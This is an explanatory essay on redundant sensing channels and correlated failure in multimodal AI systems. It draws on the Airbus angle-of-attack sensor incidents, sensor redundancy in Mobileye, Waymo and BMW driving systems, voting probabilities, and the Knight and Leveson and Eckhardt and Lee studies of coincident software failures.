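# Redundant Sensing Channels and Correlated Failure in Multimodal AI Systems

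## Channels, redundancy and the ways they are combined

Many AI systems use more than one stream of evidence about the same situation. A driverless car may carry cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and a current language model may accept text, pictures and sound in a single request. Designers add streams for extra information and for safety, since one stream may still be right when another is wrong. The safety benefit depends on the streams going wrong at different times, which is harder to arrange than it looks. Aircraft makers have duplicated sensors for decades, so some of the best-documented cases of duplicates failing together come from aviation accident investigations.

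On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 flying as XL Airways Germany Flight 888T crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan during a flight to check its systems before it was returned to its owner, Air New Zealand. All seven people aboard died, according to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on the fuselage that turn with the airflow to measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. Beyond a certain angle the wing stalls and loses lift, and the flight computers use the sensors to keep the pilots from exceeding it. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors, and water got into two of them. The water froze at about 32,000 feet. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), written by two of the bureau's investigators, describes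 the vanes stopping at identical values, though the recorded angles were 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to passages of the bureau's final report that Albright reproduces on a pilot-training site. Both angles are normal for cruise, and the crew received no warning that the sensors were stuck.

About forty minutes later the crew slowed the aircraft to show that the computers would intervene before a stall. The computers did not intervene, because the two frozen vanes still indicated an angle normal for cruise. The third sensor, which was working, set off the stall warning at 99 knots. By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to its full nose-up position. The captain applied full thrust, the nose rose past 50 degrees, and the recordings end 62 seconds after the first warning. The crew's actions contributed to the accident along with the ice.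 They had improvised the check at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus's manual specifies 14,000, and nobody used the manual trim wheel.

The investigators David and Sartorius attribute the missing protection to the matching blockage, and mention the third sensor only as the source of the stall warning. Retellings of the crash often go further and say that the computers rejected the one good sensor. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, the German accident bureau, is a better source for the comparison logic, though it covers a different flight, an Airbus A321 that left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people aboard. Sensors 1 and 2 froze during the climb, again at nearly the same angle. On this aircraft the flight computers continuously compare each of the three values with the average of all three, and reject any channel that differs too much from it. As long as channels 1 and 2 pass that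 test, the computers calculate with those two alone. The healthy third sensor was therefore already unused in their calculations when, about a minute after the crew disengaged the autopilot, the computers rejected it for disagreeing with the two frozen ones. The A320 and A321 are closely related, so the third sensor's value probably never reached the stall protection on Flight 888T either, whether or not the computers formally rejected it.

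The Bilbao crew landed safely, but the comparison logic first misled them. The onboard fault display reported a failure of sensor 3, the good one, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off its channel if necessary. Doing so changed nothing. The technicians suspected the other two sensors only after looking at the raw values, and switching off channel 2 restored normal handling. A later examination of all three sensors at the manufacturer found no damage or contamination that would explain the blockage. The US Department of Transportation has since published a rule requiring flight-control software for the whole A320 family that better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

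### Redundant and complementary channels

A modality is a kind of input, such as images, sound, text, lidar or radar. A channel is one stream of evidence together with the processing that turns it into a judgement. A car with two cameras, each feeding its own neural network, has one modality and two channels. The A320 had three channels and, for this purpose, one modality.

Channels are redundant when each can do the same job alone, so the system still works if one fails. They are complementary when each supplies something the others lack, so losing one means losing information. For example, a car with one camera and one radar may approach a traffic light where another car has stopped in front of it. The camera can show that the light is red, but the radar can't, because a lamp's colour doesn't affect a radio echo. The radar measures the distance to the stopped car and how fast the gap is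 closing, which software can only estimate from a single camera's images. A car that needs both kinds of information is better informed with two sensors than with one, but it has no spare for either. If mud covers the lens, the radar can't detect the light's colour. Because the car now depends on both sensors, the second one also adds a possible point of failure.

The same pair may be redundant for another task. In clear daylight, either sensor can probably detect that *something* large is standing in the lane ahead. In thick fog the camera may not, which leaves only the radar. Redundancy therefore depends on the task and the conditions, so the number of sensors is a poor measure of it.

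A common-cause failure is one event or defect that makes several channels fail together. On Flight 888T it was a careless rinse. In an AI system it might be low sun shining into every camera, a mislabelled set of training images that two networks share, or a single power supply. The usual measure of how strongly two channels tend to fail together is their error correlation, ρ (rho). It is 0 when their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not change the chance that the other is mistaken, and 1 when their errors always coincide. Independent channels are attractive because the chance that they all fail together is the product of their individual failure rates, which is far smaller than any one of those rates. Even a weak correlation removes most of that gain.

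However, the measure records only whether two channels are wrong on the same occasion, not whether they are wrong in the same way. The two vanes froze at matching values, so their readings seemed to corroborate each other. If they had frozen ten degrees apart, the monitoring could have detected the disagreement.

Flight 888T had another kind of check. The aircraft's computers calculated its weight in two ways, one using the angle of attack and the other using the takeoff weight and the fuel burned since. With the vanes stuck, the two results diverged, and a message to check the weight appeared on a cockpit display. Nobody noticed it, according to the findings that Albright reproduces. The comparison still detected a fault that comparing the vanes with each other had missed, because the fuel calculation shared almost nothing with the wet vanes.

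### Early and late fusion

Fusion means combining channels. In early fusion, one model takes all the inputs and produces a single prediction. In late fusion, each channel produces its own prediction, and a further step combines the predictions by a vote, an average or a fixed order of priority. Many real systems fall between the two, with separate networks for the first stages of processing and a shared network after that.

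In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) describe six ways to build a perception system for a car with several sensors, without presenting the list as exhaustive. A committee here is a group of networks that all do the same task, with a rule for reaching one answer.

| What the networks read | One network | A committee of networks |
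|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | A single network judges the scene | Several networks judge the same sensor's data |
| All sensors together (early fusion) | One network reads everything | Several networks each read everything |
| Each sensor separately (late fusion) | One network per sensor, results combined afterwards | One committee per sensor, results combined afterwards |

Gottschalk and colleagues distinguish redundancy through several sensors from redundancy through several networks, and count every design as having at least one of the two, except a single network on a single sensor. Under the stricter definition given above, one network that reads all the sensors is a borderline case. It may keep working when a sensor fails, if its training prepared it for that, but a flaw in it affects every judgement the car makes, however many sensors the network reads. A committee of networks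 on a single camera has the opposite weakness, because a poor image affects all of them.

The choice also affects testing. With late fusion, an engineer can test each channel alone and infer from the results how the whole system will perform, provided the channels' errors are close to independent. A single network that processes all the channels together produces no separate judgements to test, so, as Gottschalk and colleagues point out, engineers can only test the complete system directly.

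Early fusion has an advantage in accuracy because it can combine weak evidence from different sensors. Suppose a pedestrian at dusk leaves a faint outline in the camera image and a weak radar echo. Two separate channels might each find too little evidence and report an empty road. A single network that processes both signals could detect the pedestrian because the outline and the echo line up. Late fusion tends to discard such weak signals before they can be combined, but it produces separate judgements that somebody can compare.

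### Misses, false alarms and voting

A detector can miss something that is there or raise a false alarm about something that isn't. For a car, a miss may mean hitting a pedestrian, and a false alarm may mean braking hard on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind.

Frozen vanes caused opposite errors on the two Airbus flights. On Flight 888T they caused a miss, in which the protection stayed off as the wing approached a stall. On the flight out of Bilbao they caused a false alarm. The protection switches on at a lower angle when the aircraft flies faster, and once that threshold had fallen to 4.2 degrees, it was below the angle at which the vanes had stuck. The computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute although it was nowhere near a stall.

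Combining channels usually trades missed detections against false alarms. Gottschalk and colleagues give the example of a committee of networks that reports a pedestrian whenever at least one network does. Each added network makes the committee less likely to miss a real pedestrian but can also report one that isn't there, so they expect false alarms to rise as the committee grows. Engineers manage this trade-off with a k-out-of-n rule, under which the system works if at least k of its n channels are right.

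The number of correct channels needed, k, depends on which error the system must avoid. Suppose a car has three pedestrian detectors and brakes if any one of them fires. One correct detector is enough to prevent a miss, but on an empty road all three must be correct to prevent a false alarm. If the car brakes only when all three fire, preventing a miss takes three correct detectors and preventing a false alarm takes one. If it brakes when at least two fire, it needs two correct detectors in either case, which is much of the appeal of majority voting. Airbus's comparison of three sensors works roughly this way. It tolerates any kind of fault in one sensor, but fails if two sensors go wrong in the same way.

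A channel often reports a degree of confidence along with its verdict. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. If it reports 90 per cent confidence on a thousand occasions, it should be right on about nine hundred of them. A system may also abstain, or decline to answer, because the evidence is insufficient or contradictory. Both calibration and abstention are harder to get right with several channels. How much the stated confidence should rise when channels agree depends on how often they agree on a wrong answer, and that rate can't be calculated from each channel's accuracy alone.

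### Language models with several inputs

An omni-modal model is a language model that takes text, images or video, and sound together. A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A typical design cuts a picture into small patches, and a component called an encoder converts the patches into lists of numbers of the same length. Another encoder does this for short slices of a sound recording. Video usually goes in as a series of still frames plus the soundtrack. The main network then reads all the lists in one sequence, as if they were one long text.

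This is early fusion, or close to it. The encoders are separate, so one can fail alone, but a single network produces the only answer. Inputs that support different answers, such as a photograph of a red car and a caption that describes the car as blue, create a modality conflict. The model has no second answer to compare with the first, and its output may not show that the inputs disagreed.

### Four positions

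People who design and assess such systems disagree about the value of extra channels and hold four main positions. Supporters of each could cite the frozen vanes as evidence.

One position is that separate channels multiply safety. Its defenders could argue that three copies of one sensor, washed on the same afternoon, were never really separate, and that the comparison with fuel burned was separate and caught the fault. A second position is that nobody should assume channels are independent. Before the rinse, most engineers would have considered three sensors on different parts of a fuselage separate enough, and the next shared cause may be equally hard to foresee. A third is that fewer channels are better, because every added channel needs machinery to reconcile it with the rest, and that machinery has faults of its own. In the Bilbao case, it rejected the good sensor and produced a failure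 message against it. A fourth is that the fixed rule is at fault and should be replaced with learned weighting, in which a trained network continually adjusts how much each channel counts. Such a network might have learned to discount a vane that doesn't move for half an hour.

Some of the disagreement could be settled by measuring how often real sensors, and the networks that process their data, fail on the same occasions, and whether an added channel prevents more errors than it introduces. The case for learned weighting depends on whether the network still weights the channels well in conditions absent from its training. It is also unclear how much extra confidence agreement between channels justifies, particularly if an attacker can reach several of them at once. If safety rests on low error correlation, someone has to show that the correlation is low before the system is deployed, which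 may take as much test data as the extra channels were supposed to save.

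## The case for separate channels

Suppose a car's camera channel misses one pedestrian in a thousand. Its lidar channel, which a different team built with different hardware and software, also misses one in a thousand. If the misses are independent, the lidar channel still detects 999 of every thousand people the camera misses, so both channels miss the same person only once in a million encounters. Matching that rate with the camera alone would mean eliminating 99.9 per cent of its remaining mistakes, and the last of those probably involve rare and strange scenes.

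If n independent channels fail with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance that they all fail at once is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, or pⁿ if they all have the same failure probability p. In the example, adding a third channel that misses one pedestrian in a thousand would reduce the chance that every channel misses to one in a billion.

These figures apply to a car that brakes when any channel detects a pedestrian. A car may instead brake only when at least two of three channels do. This 2-out-of-3 vote misses the pedestrian if exactly two channels fail or if all three do. The chance that one particular pair fails while the remaining channel works is p²(1 − p), and there are three possible pairs. The chance that all three fail is p³. The total is

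3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p at one in a thousand, the vote misses about three pedestrians in a million. Because the main term is a square, cutting each channel's miss rate by a factor of ten cuts the vote's miss rate by a factor of about a hundred. But if each channel is wrong more than half the time, the vote is worse than a single channel. In fog so thick that each channel misses six pedestrians in ten, the vote misses about 65 in a hundred, even if the channels are independent.

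BMW used this kind of reasoning for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with invented numbers. A camera, a lidar and a radar each face the same 1,000 pedestrian encounters, and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. No misses in 1,000 encounters doesn't prove that a sensor never misses, so the calculation adds one imaginary miss and one imaginary success to each record, giving estimated failure rates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. With unequal channels, the probability that the vote misses a pedestrian is p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is one miss in 91,000 encounters. This is about one-ninetieth of the best single sensor's failure rate. The paper assumes independence "in this first analysis", on the grounds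 that the sensors are of different types.

Another of their examples shows why a designer might feel forced to use redundancy. The car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes, and the automated car has to notice the obstacle and brake. Given how often this happens and how badly people could be hurt, the system must fail no more than once in two million such events. By the voting formula, three independent channels could meet that target if each failed about once in 2,450 events. It is reasonable to ask an engineering team for a camera that fails that rarely, but probably not for one that fails only once in two million events.

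### Misses against false alarms

Now suppose that each channel also raises a false alarm on one in a thousand stretches of empty road. If either of two channels can trigger the brakes, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.001)², or about 0.002. This is nearly the sum of the two channels' false alarm rates, whereas the chance of a miss is the product of their miss rates. If both channels must agree before the car brakes, the false alarm rates multiply and the miss rates approximately add. The table gives the results when both kinds of error are independent across channels.

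| Channels and braking rule | Pedestrians missed | False alarms on empty road |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, either can brake | 1 in 1 million | about 2 in 1,000 |
| Two, both must agree | about 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Three, any one can brake | 1 in 1 billion | about 3 in 1,000 |
| Three, all must agree | about 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Three, any two can brake | about 3 in 1 million | about 3 in 1 million |

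With two channels, a designer has to choose which kind of error to reduce. The vote reduces both but needs a third channel. It misses three times as many pedestrians as two channels that can each trigger the brakes, but its false alarms are almost 700 times rarer. False alarms (right-hand column) also matter more than the equal rates suggest, because a car covers far more empty road than road with a pedestrian on it.

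Engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, have disagreed about how serious false alarms are. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, count hard braking at speed with a car behind as a safety failure, and propose a majority vote of three subsystems to limit both false alarms and missed detections. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, treats false alarms mainly as a matter of comfort, since needless braking causes no crash if the drivers behind keep a safe distance. But drivers often follow too closely, as Weast acknowledges, so the 2017 paper's view seems the better basis for a design.

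The BMW system avoids part of the problem by using the vote only as a safety check. In ordinary driving, a "comfort channel" that fuses data from all the sensors controls the car. Separate camera, lidar and radar channels each check whether the car is keeping a safe distance, and the system switches to a fallback manoeuvre if at least two of them find that it isn't. The fused channel can still use faint evidence that a vote would discard. If it fails to react to something that two sensors can each detect clearly, the separate channels trigger the fallback.

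A third channel can also help when two fail together. In simulated driving tests, *The Safety Shell* (2023) injected faults into two channels at once, and collisions increased in several two-channel designs. A version with a third channel was clearly better at keeping the car in operation, even though that channel had its own limitations.

### Light, laser pulses and radio waves

Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities is only as accurate as the assumption that the channels fail independently, and the argument for that assumption is mostly physical. A camera records light from the sun, street lamps or headlights, so it works poorly when there is too little light or when low sun shines straight into the lens. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness doesn't affect it. Radar sends out its own radio waves, and it measures speed directly because movement shifts the frequency of the echo.

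Fog affects cameras, lidar and radar differently because of their wavelengths. A typical fog droplet is about a hundredth of a millimetre across, several times the wavelength of visible light or of a lidar pulse, so it scatters both. The waves from a typical car radar are about four millimetres long and pass through fog almost undisturbed. But radar produces a coarse picture, and a metal plate lying on the road can cause it to make errors, whereas metal itself is unlikely to cause problems for a camera.

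Camera and lidar are a difficult pair to treat as independent, since fog, heavy rain and snow disturb both. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua reply that the two make different mistakes in such weather. The camera misses real objects, while the lidar detects "ghosts" when its pulses bounce off particles in the air. Because a vote counts misses and ghosts separately, a miss by one and a ghost from the other don't add up to a joint failure. This argument is too generous to lidar. According to the trade publication Electronics360's *System redundancy in self-driving cars* (2021), lidar also "loses sight in heavy snow and rain", which is the same kind of mistake the camera makes. I find the Mobileye researchers' second reply more convincing on its face. A car whose lidar is impaired can slow down, and an emergency stop at low speed is much less dangerous.

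The proof also doesn't require perfect independence. It assumes only that two channels fail together at most c times as often as independent channels would, which limits the vote's miss rate to 3cp². If each channel misses one pedestrian in a thousand and c is 10, the vote misses at most 30 in a million, about 33 times fewer than one channel. The errors must still be nearly uncorrelated, though. At that failure rate, a c of 10 corresponds to an error correlation ρ of only about 0.009, and only measurement can show whether real sensors stay below it.

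### Mobileye's two complete systems

Mobileye bases its driverless-car design, which it calls True Redundancy, on this argument. One subsystem uses only cameras, and the other uses only radar and lidar. Each builds a complete model of the relevant road users and objects in the scene. The company ran a separate fleet of test cars for each subsystem to check that it could drive without the other, according to Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020). In the finished car, the camera subsystem is the "backbone" and the radar-lidar subsystem is the backup.

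Mobileye distinguishes this from fusing all the sensors into a single model of the scene. A car that uses fusion may carry just as many sensors, but Mobileye calls them complementary because the single model relies on all of them. Weast argues that if mud covers the front camera, such a model probably can't interpret the scene safely, since its designers assumed that all the sensors would be working. Electronics360 cites a fatal crash in 2016 as an example of sensors without redundancy. The camera system of a Tesla Model S, dazzled by the sun, failed to recognise a light-coloured lorry crossing the road. The car also had radar, but its perception system wasn't fully set up to use the radar as a backup.

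Mobileye states that the probability of missing a critical object is "the product of missing the object in each ...". Amnon Shashua, the company's co-founder, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment. The product rule can't cover everything on the road, since only the cameras can detect a traffic light's colour. Two channels also can't produce a majority when they disagree, so the product applies to missed objects only if the car responds to a detection by either one, and responding to either one makes false alarms add up.

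The same multiplication supports the company's argument about testing. Shashua estimates that human drivers cause about one crash in every 50,000 hours of driving, ITS International reports. At that rate, a fleet of 50,000 cars would cause about one crash an hour, so Shashua wants the perception system to be a thousand times better. Weast sets a target of one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours. A hundred test cars driving day and night would need more than eleven years to drive that many hours. But if two independent subsystems each fail once in 10,000 hours, both fail within the same hour only once in 100 million hours. A hundred cars can drive 10,000 hours in just over four days. Establishing either rate with confidence would take several times as long, but testing the subsystems separately would still be much faster.

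Mobileye's web page *True Redundancy* puts validation at "tens of thousands" of hours per channel, compared with "hundreds of millions" for a system that fuses its sensors first. The company's 2020 article gives the larger figure only as "millions", so the exact reduction is uncertain. Each software update needs fresh validation, so a developer would benefit repeatedly, but only if the subsystems' failures are independent, as Gottschalk and colleagues caution.

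An average can also hide a weakness, because two channels might meet the target over millions of hours and still fail together every time in one unusual kind of scene. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, accept that a long average time between failures is not enough, and also require eliminating unreasonable risks. The design had not yet been tested in driverless service in the summer of 2026, when Shashua told journalists that Mobileye was "very close to taking out the driver", according to Globes' *Only Tesla and Mobileye have both autonomous vehicles and robots*.

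### Waymo's case for more information

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, also uses cameras, lidar and radar, but for a partly different reason. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) describes an August 2026 talk by Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov. Dolgov says that for a car that has to be much safer than a human driver, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". He accepts that people drive with their eyes alone, and that cameras are a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching a human driver.

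A curve might flatten because better software can't recover information that the sensors didn't capture. Suppose that in one of every 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian, the camera image contains no usable trace of the person. Software can't reduce these misses, so the miss rate never falls below one in 100,000 unless the car avoids such situations, for example by slowing down. Going from 90 to 99 per cent reliability is comparatively easy, and by Dolgov's account each further nine takes about ten times as much effort as the one before. A developer could therefore see years of rapid improvement before discovering that the sensors were inadequate. Tesla, which relies on cameras alone, disputes that cameras are inadequate.

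Dolgov showed scenes in which the camera recorded almost nothing. In a dust storm in Phoenix, the lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside whom the camera could barely see. In other scenes, people climbed over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and children chased dogs across an unlit street. Dolgov also showed a Waymo car that had caught a tree branch its wipers couldn't remove. The branch blocked the view, so the car used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot.

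Dolgov said of the sensor types, "They're not backups to each other." Intel's *Mobileye AVs Now Driving with Full Sensing Suite* says that Mobileye's two subsystems "serve as backups to each other instead of as complementary systems". The difference is partly in wording. Waymo argues from complementarity as much as from redundancy, since cameras supply colour and fine detail, lidar three-dimensional shape, and radar speed. But in the dust storm the lidar did the camera's job of finding a pedestrian, and after the branch struck, the remaining sensors were a backup in the ordinary sense. They were enough to get the car home, which is easier than carrying passengers all day.

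At Waymo, each type of sensor has its own encoder, and the system then fuses the encoders' outputs into a single view of the world. The sensors therefore don't produce separate detections whose failure probabilities could be multiplied under the product rule, and a mistake in the shared stage can undermine the evidence from every sensor at once.

Electrek reports that over 220 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than the company estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is good evidence for the system as a whole, but it can't show how much of the improvement comes from the extra sensors, since Waymo's software, maps and choice of service areas also contribute. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes a comparison that isolates the sensors' contribution more directly. Waymo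 trained its models with one or more sensor types removed and found visibility far worse than with all three, though visibility in training is still an indirect measure of crashes avoided.

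## The case against assuming independent errors

Critics of the assumption that channels fail independently generally accept that two channels are better than one. They dispute the size of the gain, because a correlation too weak to notice in everyday use can remove most of it.

Suppose two channels each fail with probability p, and write 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The covariance of the two records is the chance that both channels fail, minus p², which is what that chance would be under independence. Dividing the covariance by p(1 − p), the variance of each record, gives the error correlation:

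ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives the failure probability of the pair:

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

When p is small, 1 − p is nearly 1, so the probability that both channels fail is about ρp + p². If ρ is larger than p, the correlation accounts for most of the joint failures. The table uses p = 0.0001, which means each channel fails once in 10,000 occasions.

| Error correlation ρ | Both channels fail | Gain over one channel |
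|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 50 million | 5,000 times |
| 0.001 | 1 in 9 million | about 900 times |
| 0.01 | about 1 in a million | about 100 times |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 10 times |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | none |

In the Mobileye argument, two subsystems that each fail once in 10,000 hours would beat Weast's target of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours by a factor of ten if their failures were independent. A correlation of 0.01 would make joint failure about a hundred times more likely, so the pair would miss the target by a factor of ten. To meet it, they would need a correlation below about 0.0009.

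Engineers watching the test cars would struggle to detect a correlation of 0.01 between channel failures, because when one channel failed, the other would still work about 99 times in 100. If the correlation stays at 0.01, making each channel ten times more reliable makes the pair only about ten times more reliable, whereas a pair of independent channels would become a hundred times more reliable. Gottschalk and colleagues remark that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature, and the correlations they measured between simple image classifiers were at least ten times higher.

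### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of whether errors are independent concerns ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs every version and selects an output by vote. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used separately written software in the A320, although the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Supporters of the method hoped that teams that did not communicate would make unrelated mistakes.

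Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that a common set wouldn't filter out shared faults.

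Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine, on the same million randomly generated cases. They compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the cases.

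At least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate how many such cases independence would produce. If the 27 programs fail independently at rates p₁ to p₂₇, the chance that none fails is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). Subtracting both this and the chance that exactly one fails from 1 gives the chance that two or more fail. It comes to about 126 cases in a million, a tenth of the number observed. The standard deviation of the expected count is about 11, and the observed count was 100.51 standard deviations too high. A figure above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

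Chance is even less likely to explain the cases where three or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened less than once in the million cases, on average. It happened 704 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

In the published counts, program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 of the million cases, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323. Their error correlation works out to about 0.59. Program 20 would have been no help as a backup for program 8 in any of these cases. Many other pairs never failed together.

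Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attribute the mistake to the students' poor grasp of geometry, because the specification was clear.

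### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph attacked the result for several years. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics objected that the experiment measured only a "casual programming process" and its "classroom programmers", without the strict rules that proper N-version programming requires. They also considered the task too small, with a specification of six pages, and 200 acceptance cases too few. They cited their own UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

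The reply to this last point is the most convincing. A vote fails when most of the programs fail on the same input, whether or not they share a fault. Many of the coincident failures in the 27 programs came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. Counting identical faults therefore can't establish independence, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence.

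They also defend the quality of the programs, which failed on average seven times in 10,000 cases. The rate was 27 in 100 in an earlier experiment by Kelly, though they concede that its inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. As for size, UCLA's specification was 64 pages long partly because it prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

The complaint that Knight and Leveson used students as programmers is harder to dismiss. They reply that the UCLA programmers were students too, and that one of their own participants, who had more than ten years of professional experience, made errors that coincided with those of a student who had none. This is a fair reply to the UCLA researchers, but it doesn't show how often teams of professionals would fail together.

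The finding does not depend on one task. Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight, Kelly and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, studied 20 versions of an aerospace program written by 60 programmers at four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, this study also rejected the assumption of independent errors.

Bishop (1995) later gave the critics some support on a point they hadn't raised. *Review of Software Design Diversity* argues that the interceptor task may be close to a worst case because of the way it hides errors. Suppose a car brakes if it detects a pedestrian, a cyclist or a stopped vehicle. A channel that misses the pedestrian still gives the right command if it detects a stopped lorry in the lane. The miss matters only when nothing else calls for braking, and those moments are the same for every channel. If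 nothing else calls for braking on a tenth of occasions, two channels with unrelated misses will give wrong commands together ten times as often as independence predicts. The interceptor program contains many such either-or steps, and Bishop estimates that they could multiply coincident failures by ten or even a hundred.

### Why independent work leads to shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that teams working in complete isolation should expect to fail together, even without hidden errors. Their short argument applies to any kind of channel.

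Of all the programs that teams might write for a task, a proportion θ(x) fail on input x. We call θ(x) the input's difficulty. If we pick two of these programs independently at random, their failures on any particular input x are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)².

In use, however, nobody knows in advance which input will come next. The failure rate of a single program is the average of θ(x) over all the inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Call this average p. The failure rate of the pair is the average of θ(x)². For any varying quantity, the average of the square is the square of the average plus the variance, so:

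P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

Unless every input is equally difficult, the variance is positive, and two separately developed programs fail together more often than independence predicts, on average over the possible pairs. Comparing this with the earlier formula shows that the correlation is Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)).

Suppose that two pedestrian detectors encounter people only in clear air or dense fog, and that fog accounts for one encounter in a hundred. Neither detector misses anybody in clear air. In fog, each misses one person in ten, independently of the other. Each detector's overall miss rate is then 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If their errors were independent overall, both would miss the same person in one encounter in a million. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. The correlation is about 0.1, and all of it comes from the difference between fog and clear air. Because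 misses happen only in fog, somebody who doesn't know the weather but learns that one detector has missed a person should raise their estimate of the other's chance of a miss from one in a thousand to one in ten.

The size of the effect depends on how unevenly the difficulty is spread. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that both land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails 26 per cent of the time, barely more than the 25 per cent expected if they were independent. Rare but very difficult inputs raise joint failures much further above the rate expected under independence. Such inputs are probably closer to what a well-developed detector faces, since its makers will already have dealt with the common difficulties.

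Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a hypothetical case in which about 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail and the hardest inputs cause a tenth of all programs to fail. A majority vote of five programs is then about a hundred times more reliable than a single program, whereas assuming independent errors would predict a gain of more than 100,000 times. Reaching a failure rate of one in a billion takes 17 programs, rather than the five predicted under independence.

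Adding programs to a majority vote eventually stops helping if some inputs cause more than half of them to fail. The majority is usually wrong on those inputs, and adding programs makes it more likely to be wrong. As the vote grows, the system's failure rate therefore approaches the share of such inputs instead of zero. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a vote of seven programs fails less often than any larger vote.

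The theorem concerns the average pair, so a particular pair may do better, and two programs might even fail on entirely separate inputs. But a designer can't assume this without measuring it. The model can't replace that measurement, because, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, estimating θ(x) directly would take many separately developed programs.

### Choosing channels with different difficulties

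Eckhardt and Lee assume that every team draws on the same range of methods, and therefore finds the same inputs hard. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input then has one difficulty for method A, θ_A(x), and another for method B, θ_B(x). The chance that both channels fail on it is the product of the two, and averaging over all inputs gives:

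P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for channel A tend to be easy for channel B, the two fail together less often than independent channels would.

Suppose that half of all encounters occur on unlit roads and half in daylight beside a steel barrier that clutters the radar signal. On unlit roads, the camera misses 19 people in 10,000 and the radar misses one. Beside the barrier, these rates are reversed. Each sensor has an overall miss rate of one in a thousand. If their misses are independent within each setting, both sensors miss the same person only 0.19 times per million encounters, about a fifth of the rate predicted by assuming independence overall. The error correlation is about −0.0008, which, although small, is close to the lowest possible value of about −0.001 for failures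 this rare.

If a blizzard also affects one encounter in a thousand, and each sensor misses one person in ten during it, the rate of joint misses rises to about ten in a million, roughly eight times what independence predicts. This one rare condition that impairs both sensors outweighs the benefit of their different weaknesses, although the pair still misses about a hundred times fewer people than either sensor alone.

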